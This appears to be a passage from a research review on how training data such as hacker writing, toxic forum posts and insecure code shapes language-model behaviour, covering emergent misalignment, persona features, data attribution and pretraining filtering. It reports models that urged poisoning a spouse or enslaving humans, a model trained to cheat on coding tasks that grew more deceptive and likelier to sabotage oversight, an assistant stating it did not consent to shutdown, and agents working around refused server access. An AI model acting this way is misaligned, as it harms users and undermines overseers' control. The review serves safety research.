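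Another option is to teach a model that a behavior belongs only in certain settings. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), researchers trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents about AIs that misbehave in a special mode, marked by a new token, and behave well everywhere else. According to Young, one of the researchers, this let them control where misbehavior carried over. A similar method might help teach a model that the bypass it would use in a hacking contest is not allowed on an employer's server.

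Developers can also rewrite text to change its tone. In *Generative Data Refinement* (2025), researchers used a language model to rewrite 100,000 pairs of 4chan messages, aiming to remove the abuse and keep any useful facts. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports that training on a rewritten corpus made models much less toxic, with little effect on performance at other tasks. The rewriting sometimes weakened sarcasm and other stylistic features. In the small-corpus experiment on bias, though, rewriting toxic sentences helped much less than deleting them.

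Developers could rewrite Phrack articles to remove the attitude while keeping the techniques. But if the 4chan result also applies to hacker writing, removing the attitude from the corpus could make a model less able to recognise it and post-training less effective at suppressing it.

### From these experiments to hacker writing

The stories that Tice and colleagues added are about AIs, while hacker writing is mostly about people. A model told that it is an AI assistant is probably more likely to draw on stories about AI assistants than to act like someone posting in a criminal forum. That could change when the task resembles hacking. For example, an agent in a capture-the-flag contest is in a situation described in many human write-ups but few stories about AI.

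Hacker writing is also less focused than the added documents, which concentrated on the choice between a good and a bad action. Tice and colleagues also tried ordinary fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a kind AI companion, but it worked much less well. They suggest that too much of the text was about plot and scenery. Most of a Phrack article is about technique, so the attitude it expresses could have a weaker effect for the same reason.

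The AI stories made up about 1% of the training text and the 4chan posts 5 to 25%, whereas all of HackerSignal would be about 0.01% of a 5-trillion-token corpus. A small amount of text can still have an effect if it comes late in training. The 500 million tokens of bad stories that had the strongest effect on a raw model made up only about 0.1% of its training text. HackerSignal is roughly that size, but in an ordinary corpus its posts would be scattered throughout pretraining. Hacker text may therefore matter more when a developer includes it in midtraining, for instance to improve a model's security skills.

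Neither experiment measured behavior close to a security agent's. Tice and colleagues used two-option questions, and Li and colleagues scored how abusive a model's writing was. Their models had no tools and never had to decide what to do after a server refused them access. The results may not carry over to agents. In OpenAI's experiment, the same AI stories changed a model's answers to Tice and colleagues' questions but made no significant difference to its average behavior as an agent.

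## Fine-tuning on insecure code

The AI stories and 4chan posts had little to do with computer security. In a better-known experiment, researchers trained models on code with security holes, but at a later stage, through fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is a form of post-training in which developers train a finished model further on a small, specialised dataset. The code changed how the models answered questions unrelated to programming.

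### The experiment and its controls

Jan Betley, of the nonprofit Truthful AI, and his colleagues first reported the result in February 2025. They collected 6,000 examples of a programming request followed by an answer with a security flaw, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). Nothing in the examples pointed out the flaws. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o and several other models on these examples, then asked the models unrelated questions.

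The fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote that AIs should enslave humans, and it advised a user who was fed up with their husband to poison him with antifreeze. It gave malicious answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% on a larger set. The ordinary GPT-4o almost never did. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behavior that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples.

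The effect was weaker in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and GPT-4o mini showed it only when asked for code. Some open models also showed it. Losing the habit of refusing does not fully explain the effect, since the model still refused to give a recipe for napalm. Models fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests also gave far fewer malicious answers to innocent questions than models fine-tuned on insecure code.

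*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the two control datasets from the original experiment. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers, but the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on secure programming. Neither dataset made the models broadly misaligned in the original tests.

The class control shows that the insecure code alone didn't cause the effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that the implied intent matters. A helpful assistant has a good reason to give a teacher flawed code, but an assistant that gives it to an unsuspecting user looks malicious.

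A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose a model starts with a 1% chance that an answer comes from a malicious writer. A malicious writer adds a security flaw half the time, and a helpful one does so by accident 1% of the time. After an answer with a flaw, the chance that the writer is malicious is

(0.01 × 0.5) ÷ (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.34.

If the user asked for the flaw, both kinds of writer would include it, so the chance that the writer is malicious stays at 1%. Training doesn't carry out this calculation explicitly, but it favors whatever makes the answers easier to predict, and unrequested flaws are easier to predict if the writer is malicious.

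### Teaching texts and criminal posts

By the same reasoning, the same exploit could teach a model different norms in a textbook than in a criminal's post. The textbook gives an innocent reason for the code, while the post connects it with someone who wants to steal. When OffSec took over str0ke's archive, the pages around the exploits changed, and that change might affect a model more than the code does.

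But criminal posts also differ from Betley's insecure examples, in which the assistant deceives the person it is supposed to help. Someone who posts an exploit on a forum usually says what it is, and the victims are other people. In that respect, the post is closer to the control in which the user asks for insecure code for a class.

Deception may be an important part of the effect. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o. Misalignment rose most on a test of deception, by 23.1 percentage points, compared with 13.4 on their general test. They suggest that the model may treat undisclosed insecure code as a kind of lie. Neither of the original controls covers code whose author is honest with the reader but means to hurt someone else, which is the case most like a criminal forum.

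Dubiński and colleagues retested the class control with GPT-4.1 and found some misalignment. The model trained on class requests gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt resembled the classroom requests in its training data. A model trained on secure code gave almost none in either case. With GPT-4o, the rate on classroom-like prompts was only 0.3%, so the effect may depend on the model.

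An innocent explanation may therefore limit bad behavior to certain settings without removing it. A model trained on capture-the-flag write-ups could likewise behave well in conversation and badly when a task looks like a contest. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) found a related problem, in which models learned a behavior that was fine in one context and repeated it where it wasn't. Its examples involved gender equality, privacy and physical safety, but the same problem could also occur with penetration testing.

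A direct test would fine-tune one model on authorised security work and another on criminal intrusions that use the same techniques, then check both for harmful behaviour outside security tasks. *CyberLLMInstruct* comes closest to this test, but its data included malicious instructions, so its results can't show whether training on lawful security work alone makes a model malicious in general.

### Persona features

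In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of the effect inside GPT-4o. They first reproduced the effect, and also produced it with wrong advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into features, each corresponding to a direction like those in the 4chan experiment. They trained the autoencoder on GPT-4o's pretraining data because they expected the important features to have formed during pretraining.

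The team measured how active each of 2.1 million features was on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and picked 1,000 candidates whose activity had increased. They then turned each candidate up in the original model to see whether it caused misalignment, and kept the ten with the strongest effect. Turning these ten down made the misaligned models behave better.

OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) calls the strongest one the "toxic persona" feature. The passages that activated it most in a public collection of web text were mainly quotes from morally questionable characters, such as wartime German airmen joking about firing on a crowd, a schemer in a piece of fan fiction, and a man boasting about his system for seducing women. In chat logs, the feature responded most to jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's restrictions),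 particularly those that ask the model to play a character.

Most of the other nine features relate to sarcasm or fiction, and none of their descriptions mentions hacking. Wang and colleagues think that the model learns many characters, or personas, in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the personas most likely to give such answers, along with the rest of those personas' behavior. A later OpenAI post, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, adds that some other features become less active, and that reactivating them can also improve the model's behavior.

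In the Science Media Centre's *“Bad behaviour” begets “bad behaviour” in AI*, Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute suggested a more direct connection with hackers. Models might link insecure code with wrongdoing because people share such code on forums where they also discuss other crimes. This is plausible but untested, and it can't explain the whole effect, since fine-tuning on bad car advice also causes it.

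Forums could still explain some of the distinctive behavior of models trained on insecure code. Wang and colleagues found that these models more often mention wanting control or violating privacy, while models trained on bad advice tend to give users harmful advice. However, they attribute the unusual results for code mainly to how the examples were generated.

Conversely, fine-tuning models on hazardous text seems to make their code less secure. *SoK* (2025), a study of the security of AI-written code, reports that fine-tuning on hazardous text without any code increased the vulnerabilities in the models' code by 34%, more than twice the effect of harmless text.

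### Tests with human-written text

Betley's and OpenAI's main experiments used answers written by language models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) asked whether ordinary web pages could have the same effect. They found features that caused misalignment in four open models, then searched a million web documents for text that activated those features.

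The features responded to villains, stories of domination and mocking prose. Some features related to jailbreaks responded to documents about exploiting restrictions and bypassing constraints, which sound much like hacker writing. But most of the top documents were blogs, opinion posts and descriptions of fictional characters. The collection was also sampled equally from 24 topics, so it doesn't show how common each kind of text is in pretraining.

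They then fine-tuned models on documents that activated three of the features. They first lightly cleaned the human-written text and added a matching question to each document. Models trained on this text gave misaligned answers at most 4.58% of the time, and the model with that rate was incoherent 32% of the time. When a language model wrote new questions and answers based on the same documents, the misalignment rate reached 10.42%, with less than 10% of answers incoherent. In the model that reached 10.42%, the same method applied to random documents gave a rate of 3.96%.

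The subject matter contributed to the effect, but the effect was much stronger when the material was presented as an assistant's answers than as web text. The question-and-answer format or something about the way language models write might explain the difference. Wang and colleagues also got only weak results from human-written data. Both findings give some reason to doubt that a forum post would change an assistant's character as much as the insecure-code examples did.

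### Replications and failures

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, and only two became misaligned in both of their training runs. Both were among the largest, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment declined in all four models it tested: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models.

Size can't be the only factor, though. Vetter and colleagues trained four models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and all four became misaligned, with rates between 17% and 35%. Insecure code seems to trigger misalignment less strongly than bad advice does.

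The format of the examples may be part of the reason. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote the same material as either advice or code. The code versions produced less misalignment, by an average of 52.5%. If format matters this much, a tutorial that tells the reader what to do could have a larger effect than an archive entry containing only code, even if both describe the same exploit.

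Schreiber and Goldstein also criticize the original eight questions because Betley's team picked them after seeing which ones produced interesting answers. They attribute the misalignment to training for too long. In one run, a model had learned 93% of the coding task after 8 of 40 steps and showed no significant misalignment until later. In five of the seven runs with misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned.

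*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found the effect fragile. It produced misalignment and seemed to reverse it with only a few good examples, but much of this quick recovery came from differences in answer length.

### Rival explanations

Li, Dai and colleagues dispute the idea that fine-tuning activates a general evil persona. They measured, inside the original model, how close each test question was to the fine-tuning examples. The closer it was, the worse the fine-tuned model tended to answer, with an average correlation of −0.73. Models told in a prompt to be evil showed no such consistent pattern.

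Fine-tuning on different datasets can produce different internal changes. When a direction taken from a model trained on insecure code was removed from a model trained on bad medical advice, the second model's misalignment rate rose from 4.5% to 15.3%. This is strong evidence against a single "evil" direction, but it is compatible with a model having several bad personas, each linked to certain subjects.

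Another possibility is that fine-tuning wears away a model's earlier safety training, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues. Schreiber and Goldstein's results partly support this, since the models that behaved best at the start worsened the most. But Wang and colleagues found about as much misalignment in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, so the loss of safety training can't fully explain the effect.

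Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, attributes the broad misalignment to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that limits how much a model can change. Under this limit, becoming generally malicious might be easier than learning only to write insecure code. In his experiments, misalignment was highest at intermediate limits. However, the GPT models in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* became misaligned without LoRA, so such a limit isn't necessary for misalignment.

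These explanations overlap, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that researchers have supported each with different models, data and training methods. Nobody can yet say which is right, or how much each contributes.

### From fine-tuning to a small share of pretraining

Betley's examples came at the end of training and all taught the same behavior, so they had far more influence than they would have had in a pretraining corpus. When Wang and colleagues mixed secure and insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers only once 75% of the examples were insecure, although 25% was enough when the bad examples were health advice.

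Smaller amounts of bad data can have less visible effects. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the data (300 of 6,000 examples) was bad. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on 5% insecure code still gave misaligned answers when a prompt asked for answers formatted as Python code. With 20% insecure code, such prompts raised GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers to 22.3%, although its answers to ordinary questions looked fine.

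HackerSignal would make up around 0.01% of a large corpus, a share 500 times smaller than 5%, but it contains far more than 300 documents. The fine-tuning experiments can't show whether the share or the number of documents matters more when the examples are scattered through trillions of other tokens.

Later training could weaken whatever effect remains. Wang and colleagues reduced GPT-4o's misalignment to 0.1% by training it on only 120 examples of secure code. But after training on 10,000 harmless conversations, Dubiński and colleagues' version of GPT-4o still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time when prompts resembled the insecure code, about ten times its rate on ordinary prompts.

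Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a persona from pretraining to the assistant. If so, hacker writing could supply an intruder persona. Removing hacker writing might not prevent this, because models learn about bad characters from many kinds of text. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that all four of Tice and colleagues' models became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, including the one that started with the lowest rate of misalignment.

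Conversational tests can also miss changes that matter in an agent. Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks. It scored 0% on their main test of misalignment but had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

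## Tracing behaviour back to training documents

In the fine-tuning experiments, researchers chose some documents and looked for changes in a model's behavior. Data attribution starts with something a model did and traces it back to its training documents. If an agent looked for a password after a server refused it access, attribution might show whether forum posts, contest write-ups or office manuals had made that step more likely.

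Researchers can search the training data for text the model produced, estimate each document's effect from the model's internal numbers, or remove documents and retrain the model. Only retraining measures an effect directly, but it takes by far the most compute.

### Searching for the same words

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a search tool from the Allen Institute for AI that works with the institute's OLMo models, whose training data is public. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens), including the post-training data.

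The tool finds the longest stretches of a model's answer that appear word for word in the training data. It keeps about one stretch for every 20 tokens of the answer, favoring long ones with rare words. It then fetches up to ten documents for each stretch, merges overlapping results and ranks the documents by how closely their wording fits the whole conversation. A sorted index of the corpus lets the tool trace an answer in about 4.5 seconds.

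Liu and colleagues traced a line in a Tolkien-style story to fan fiction about hobbits, and a calculation in a competition mathematics problem to a post-training dataset. Knowing which training stage included a text could also help developers address hacking behaviour in models, because they would fix a bad post-training example differently from an old forum post in the pretraining data.

A long, distinctive match shows that the model's training data contained the text, but not that the text caused the output, and Liu and colleagues warn against drawing that conclusion. The model might have learned the same words elsewhere or assembled them from parts. A document can also change a model's behavior without sharing a phrase with the output.

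Exact search works poorly on adapted code. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test of OLMoTrace, an exact-search tool, on code with renamed variables and functions. Each new name breaks the match, and for passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace was much worse than a rival method at ranking the true source first. An agent that adapts a published exploit may well rename its variables and functions, so exact search could miss even direct borrowing.

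### Estimating a document's influence

Influence functions come from statistics. They estimate how much a model's behavior would change if its training data included one more copy of a document. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, made the calculation practical for models with up to 52 billion parameters. The formula is

influence of document z on behavior f = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z).

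- **f** is the behavior, expressed as one number. It is often the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a particular answer. Its gradient, **∇f**, lists how fast f rises as each parameter increases.
- **L(z)** is the model's loss on document z, which is the prediction penalty that training tries to lower. Its gradient, **∇L(z)**, lists how fast that loss rises as each parameter increases.
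- **H**, the Hessian, is a table that describes how sharply the average loss over all the training data curves as the parameters change. Where the curve is steep, the rest of the data holds a parameter firmly in place. Multiplying by the inverse, **H⁻¹**, reduces a document's effect on such parameters.

The minus sign is there because training moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. Some papers leave it out because they calculate the effect of removing a document instead of adding one.

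Suppose a model has only two parameters and 1,000 training documents. Let f be the log probability that, after a refusal, the model's next command searches for a password. These numbers are invented:

∇f = (2, 1), and H = [4, 0; 0, 1], so H⁻¹ = [¼, 0; 0, 1].

| | Document A | Document B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gradient of the document's loss | (−4, 0) | (0, −4) |
| After multiplying by H⁻¹ | (−1, 0) | (0, −4) |
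| Influence | −(2 × −1 + 1 × 0) = 2 | −(2 × 0 + 1 × −4) = 4 |
| Change in f from one more copy (influence ÷ 1,000) | +0.002 | +0.004 |

Another copy of document B would raise a 10% probability to about 10.04%. A document with the opposite gradient, perhaps a guide that tells staff to report refusals, would lower it by about the same amount. Without the Hessian, A would score 8 and B would score 4, which reverses their order. Some methods that need less computation leave the Hessian out.

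For a model with 52 billion parameters, the Hessian would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, so Grosse and colleagues approximate it with EK-FAC. This method treats the layers as independent and builds each layer's part of the Hessian from two much smaller matrices.

Grosse and colleagues looked for the training texts that most influenced an AI assistant's statement that it didn't consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential texts, including one about Anglican bishops, only shared words with the statement, such as "continue" and "existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top text was a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, asks the crew to stay. Another described a man close to death in a desert. Grosse and colleagues concluded that role-playing comes mainly from imitating similar behavior in the training data, rather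 than from sophisticated planning.

They also found that influence was spread over many texts, and no single one accounted for an answer. For the questions they tested on a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of texts supplied between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence.

Grosse and colleagues calculated influence only for smaller pretrained models, whereas the assistant that gave the answer had gone through post-training. They say their results help explain how an answer became part of a model's initial repertoire, but not why the finished assistant chose it. That repertoire still matters when studying the effect of hacker writing, because later rewards can only build on it.

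A deeper limitation is that the formula assumes training continued until the loss could fall no further, but developers normally stop earlier. In practice, the estimate describes a small adjustment to the finished model better than a new training run, so it could miss a document that changed how the model organised its knowledge early in training.

### Texts that state a fact and texts that move the model

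Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, calculated the influence of training documents across a whole pretraining corpus. Their method, TrackStar, compresses each document's gradient to about 65,000 numbers and stores it for later searches. They applied it to an 8-billion-parameter model trained on all 160 billion tokens of English C4. The index took up 87 terabytes.

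They tested it on 5,415 facts and compared it with an ordinary keyword search, which uses no information about the model.

| | Keyword search | TrackStar |
|---|---:|---:|
| Facts for which a text stating the fact was in the top ten | 84.5% | 51.5% |
| Average rise in the fact's probability after one more training step on a top-ten text | 0.83% | 2.11% |

Keyword search was better than TrackStar at finding texts that stated the fact, but TrackStar was better at finding texts that changed the model's answer. For a question about the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, TrackStar's top result was about a professor who shared only his first name. The model may have been guessing the city from the name. Other results were irrelevant, such as a podcast description for a question about where Cadillac began.

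The same could be true of hacking. Even if a researcher finds a forum post that describes an agent's technique, other documents may have influenced the model more. TrackStar's results don't prove where a model learned something either, because they came from taking one extra training step on a finished model, not from removing a text before training.

### Recalling facts and applying methods

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) asked in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* whether models solve problems by recalling answers or by applying methods learned from many documents. They studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They sampled 5 million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, from the models' pretraining data and estimated how much each document influenced each model's answers to 40 factual questions and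 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions involved simple arithmetic, the slope of a line, or linear equations.

For the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answers to 55% of the factual questions. For the larger model, which got more obscure questions, the figure was 30%. For the reasoning questions, the answer appeared in those documents only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one. The sample contained worked steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems, but the documents with those steps didn't rank near the top.

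The documents that influenced the models' reasoning tended to show a method. A document that helped with one slope problem usually helped with others that used different numbers. Formulas or code for calculating a slope appeared among the 100 most influential documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger one.

Code was important for all three kinds of problem. Text from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, was about ten times as common among the most influential documents as in the training data overall, and other code was about twice as common. Code was also overrepresented among the documents that made the models' answers less likely, so more code doesn't necessarily help with every problem.

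Ruis and colleagues searched only a sample of the corpus, because ranking every document for one question would take about as much computing as pretraining itself. The models might therefore have relied on rare documents outside the sample. The researchers think this is unlikely, partly because the documents they found were so clearly relevant.

Many attacks, such as the one on Irregular's wiki, combine general skills. If these skills work like the slope problems, the agent drew a little on each of many documents, such as programming tutorials, questions about login systems and explanations of similar flaws. Removing one hacking forum would then barely affect them. Attacks can also rely on specific facts, such as a product's default password or which version of a program has a particular flaw. Those facts might come from a few documents, possibly including an exploit archive.

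A disposition to work around restrictions could also be general, if agents learn it from everyday troubleshooting advice. But if agents imitate characters, as the assistant in the shutdown example seems to have done, accounts of break-ins could matter more than their small number suggests. Ruis and colleagues studied only simple mathematics, so both ideas are untested.

### Removing documents and retraining

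The most direct way to measure a document's effect is to train the model again without it and compare the results. Doing this for every document would be too expensive. Tice and colleagues' models cost about $35,000 each to train, so retraining such a model once for each of HackerSignal's 6.97 million forum posts would cost about $244 billion.

Removing a single document and retraining could mislead. If a corpus contains twelve copies of a Phrack article, removing one may change nothing even if removing all twelve would. Chance differences between training runs can also easily hide the effect of one document. Researchers therefore usually remove a group of related documents. With enough repeated runs, this can show that the group caused a difference, at least for that model and training method. Filtering a whole subject out of pretraining is a larger version of this test.

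Researchers can also use retraining to check influence estimates. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that the estimates performed poorly in most of their tests. One reason they gave is that a change in a model's parameters doesn't always change its behavior.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test on pretraining in *Under the Influence*. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact. They then chose questions that only the model trained on the full data answered correctly. The removed sentences had evidently made the difference on these questions, so a good influence method should rank those sentences near the top.

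The results depended heavily on the subject. With the best method, up to 86% of the top ten sentences contained the right pattern for phrases like "there are few cars", but only 30% did for words like "himself". For facts, the best figures were 35% on general text and 26% on Wikipedia. Most of the other top sentences were related to the question. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten mentioned only one of the two names in the fact. Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once, and larger models may behave differently.

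The same experiment shows how hard it is to remove knowledge. The Wikipedia model correctly answered about 660 of the 3,221 facts that its training data supported well. A model retrained without the sentences linking the two names, and without many that mentioned only one of them, still got about 400 of those 660 right. It may have guessed some from related facts or from which answers are common. Removing every post that describes a hacking technique could similarly leave much of the skill in place.

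Different attribution methods can also give different answers. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes that no single method performed best across the tasks in the DATE-LM benchmark. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. This could become a problem if people use attribution to blame an attack on a particular forum or publisher.

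### Studies of misaligned answers and refusals

No published study appears to have traced a model's performance on a hacking task, or an agent's attack, to training documents. Several studies have traced misaligned answers or refusals, but only to small fine-tuning datasets.

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned an OLMo model with 7 billion parameters on 5,900 examples of bad advice about careers, cars or education. The model trained on career advice gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time to a varied set of questions. The researchers estimated each example's influence on this behavior, removed a fifth of the examples and retrained the model, with 12 runs per condition.

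| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---:|
| None | about 45% |
| A random 20% | about 45% |
| The most influential 20% | about 40% |
| The least influential 20% | almost 55% |

Some bad examples therefore did much more damage than others. A program that rates how harmful a text is was worse at telling them apart. Filtering hacker writing by how criminal it looks therefore calls for care, since the most alarming posts may not have the most effect.

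The influence scores carried over only partly to other models. For the car advice, the correlation between different models' scores was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, and for the other two subjects it was sometimes negative. Scores from repeated runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Paulo and colleagues couldn't explain what made an example influential. Overconfident and clearly wrong advice tended to score higher, but selecting examples by those qualities worked less well than selecting them by influence score.

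*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) traces the activity of an internal direction, rather than a single answer, back to training data. The direction is linked to a trait such as "evil", similar to the persona features described earlier. The paper's datasets included insecure code. For a violent answer that also mentioned identity checks and privacy, ordinary influence functions picked out text about legal terms and tax relief, while the paper's method picked out text about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

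The rankings were also checked by retraining. A model trained on the full insecure-code dataset, half of which was harmless, scored about 1 out of 100 for evil. Training on just the most influential examples raised the score about tenfold. A few examples can have an effect that is obscured when the model trains on the rest of the dataset too.

Two studies of refusals had more mixed results. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) fitted a simple formula that predicts from 75 internal features whether a small Llama model will refuse. They estimated how each of 200 training examples would change the formula, and removing the examples they flagged raised accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points. But on a mix of harmful and harmless requests, the formula predicted refusals correctly only 69.6% of the time, compared with 68% for always guessing the more common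 outcome. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports that rewriting influential training answers could make a model refuse harmful requests more often or less often, but the rewriting that increased refusals also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

The retraining checks make these studies fairly good evidence about fine-tuning. In pretraining, a researcher would have to find weak effects among billions of documents, most of them unrelated to the behavior.

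### Why agent runs are harder to trace

An influence calculation requires a single number to represent the behavior. For a short answer, its log probability works well, but an agent's run can include hundreds of commands and their output. In a run of a million tokens, a decisive 20-token command makes up 0.002% of the total, so tracing the whole run would mostly find documents about routine commands.

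Researchers who trace only the command that carries out an attack may miss the choice that led to it, because the command's probability depends on everything before it. Once an agent has written that it will attack a server, the next command may be almost inevitable. The important choice could have come many steps earlier, or in a message from another agent.

*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) presents a benchmark for tracing an unsafe action to an earlier part of the run, such as an instruction, a tool's output or a stored memory. This kind of tracing might show that a lead agent's message set off an attack, but it can't show which training documents made the model likely to attack in response.

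Reinforcement learning also makes behaviour harder to trace, because the agent learns from its own attempts as well as from documents people wrote. Grosse and colleagues left the combination of pretraining and later training to future work, and Ruis and colleagues ignored the influence of fine-tuning data. OpenAI saw probing become more common during later training, so a calculation limited to pretraining documents would leave out the stage when it increased.

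Calculating influence also requires the model's parameters and its training data. Outsiders have both for OLMo but neither for GPT-5.6 Sol or Mythos 5, so only OpenAI and Anthropic could try to trace what those models' agents did in July 2026 back to particular documents.

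## Removing a subject from pretraining data

Data filtering starts with a subject rather than a model's behavior. Developers find and remove the documents about that subject, then train a model on the rest of the corpus. If they also train a model on the full corpus, they can compare the two.

The best tests of filtering, which concern biology and medicine, give good evidence that it can keep a model from learning a body of knowledge. There is much less evidence that it works for habits.

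### Filtering out biothreat knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning facts related to biological weapons. They tested for this knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about facts that are fairly harmless but closely related to dangerous ones.

The filter has two stages. In the first, a language model listed key terms from 24,453 documents on the unwanted subject, and a simple program searched the training data for these terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the total, were kept without further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier estimated how likely each of the remaining documents was to be about the subject. Since most documents never reached the classifier, it used only 0.83% of the computation needed to train the model.

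The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, including 50 billion in midtraining. One model received the full corpus. For another, they dropped every document with two or more of the listed terms, without using the classifier, which removed 8.4% of pretraining documents and 9.4% of midtraining documents. For a third, they used the classifier to keep harmless midtraining documents, so they removed only 5% of the midtraining set.

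Always choosing the longest answer on WMDP-Bio scores 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. The team therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and made a harder version in which a model judges each answer without seeing the alternatives. On the harder version, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On the multiple-choice version, they scored below the unfiltered model but above models treated with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. The filtered models showed no noticeable loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

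O'Brien and colleagues also had a language model rewrite biology documents to include errors, then used the false documents in midtraining. This didn't clearly improve on filtering, and later training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even incorrect text made the models more familiar with biology concepts.

The main limit of filtering is that a model can still use information in its prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. When the prompt included the summary, the models trained on filtered data answered well.

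This limit matters more for agents than for chatbots, because agents can search the web, read source code and download manuals. But the questions were easy to answer with the summary, and breaking into a computer takes more than reading a description of how to do it. A filtered agent might benefit less from what it looks up than these models did. O'Brien and colleagues tested only models that answer questions, so their results can't show how much less.

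### Masking tokens instead of dropping documents

A document-level filter has to keep or discard a whole page. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead removed individual tokens. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to keep them from learning medicine while preserving related knowledge of biology.

Models can learn a subject from short passages in documents about something else. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from phrases quoted in English pages. A document filter can remove such passages only by discarding a lot of useful text around them. One article in Rathi and Radford's data, about growing vegetables without soil, briefly mentions food poisoning. A token filter can hide the few medical words and keep the rest.

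They tried two methods, loss masking and removal. In loss masking, the model still reads a medical token but isn't trained to predict it. CyBERTuned's training used the same method for random codes in security articles. Removal also replaces the medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

To label the tokens, Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, the type of tool that OpenAI used to find the toxic persona feature. They identified 600 features related to medicine. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, or if it activated one and was next to a token already labelled medical. The second rule helped label whole phrases such as "insert the catheter". They then trained a classifier that needed less compute on these labels to process the full corpus. It uses the text on both sides of a token, because only the context shows whether "virus"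 refers to a disease or a computer program.

In models with 521 million parameters, token filtering reduced medical ability as much as document filtering did, with less damage to biology. The difference was much larger at 1.8 billion parameters, where a model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, and one of them wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". They lost a little ability in biology but showed no noticeable loss in other subjects.

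Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect in larger models. The filtered models still improved at medical text with size, but more slowly than the unfiltered ones. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found the same pattern in models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data and compared models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The models predicted the effects of mutations in viral proteins, and the correlation between their predictions and laboratory results rose by 0.196 from the smallest to the largest unfiltered model, compared with 0.071 for the filtered models. For other proteins, the increases were almost identical with and without filtering.

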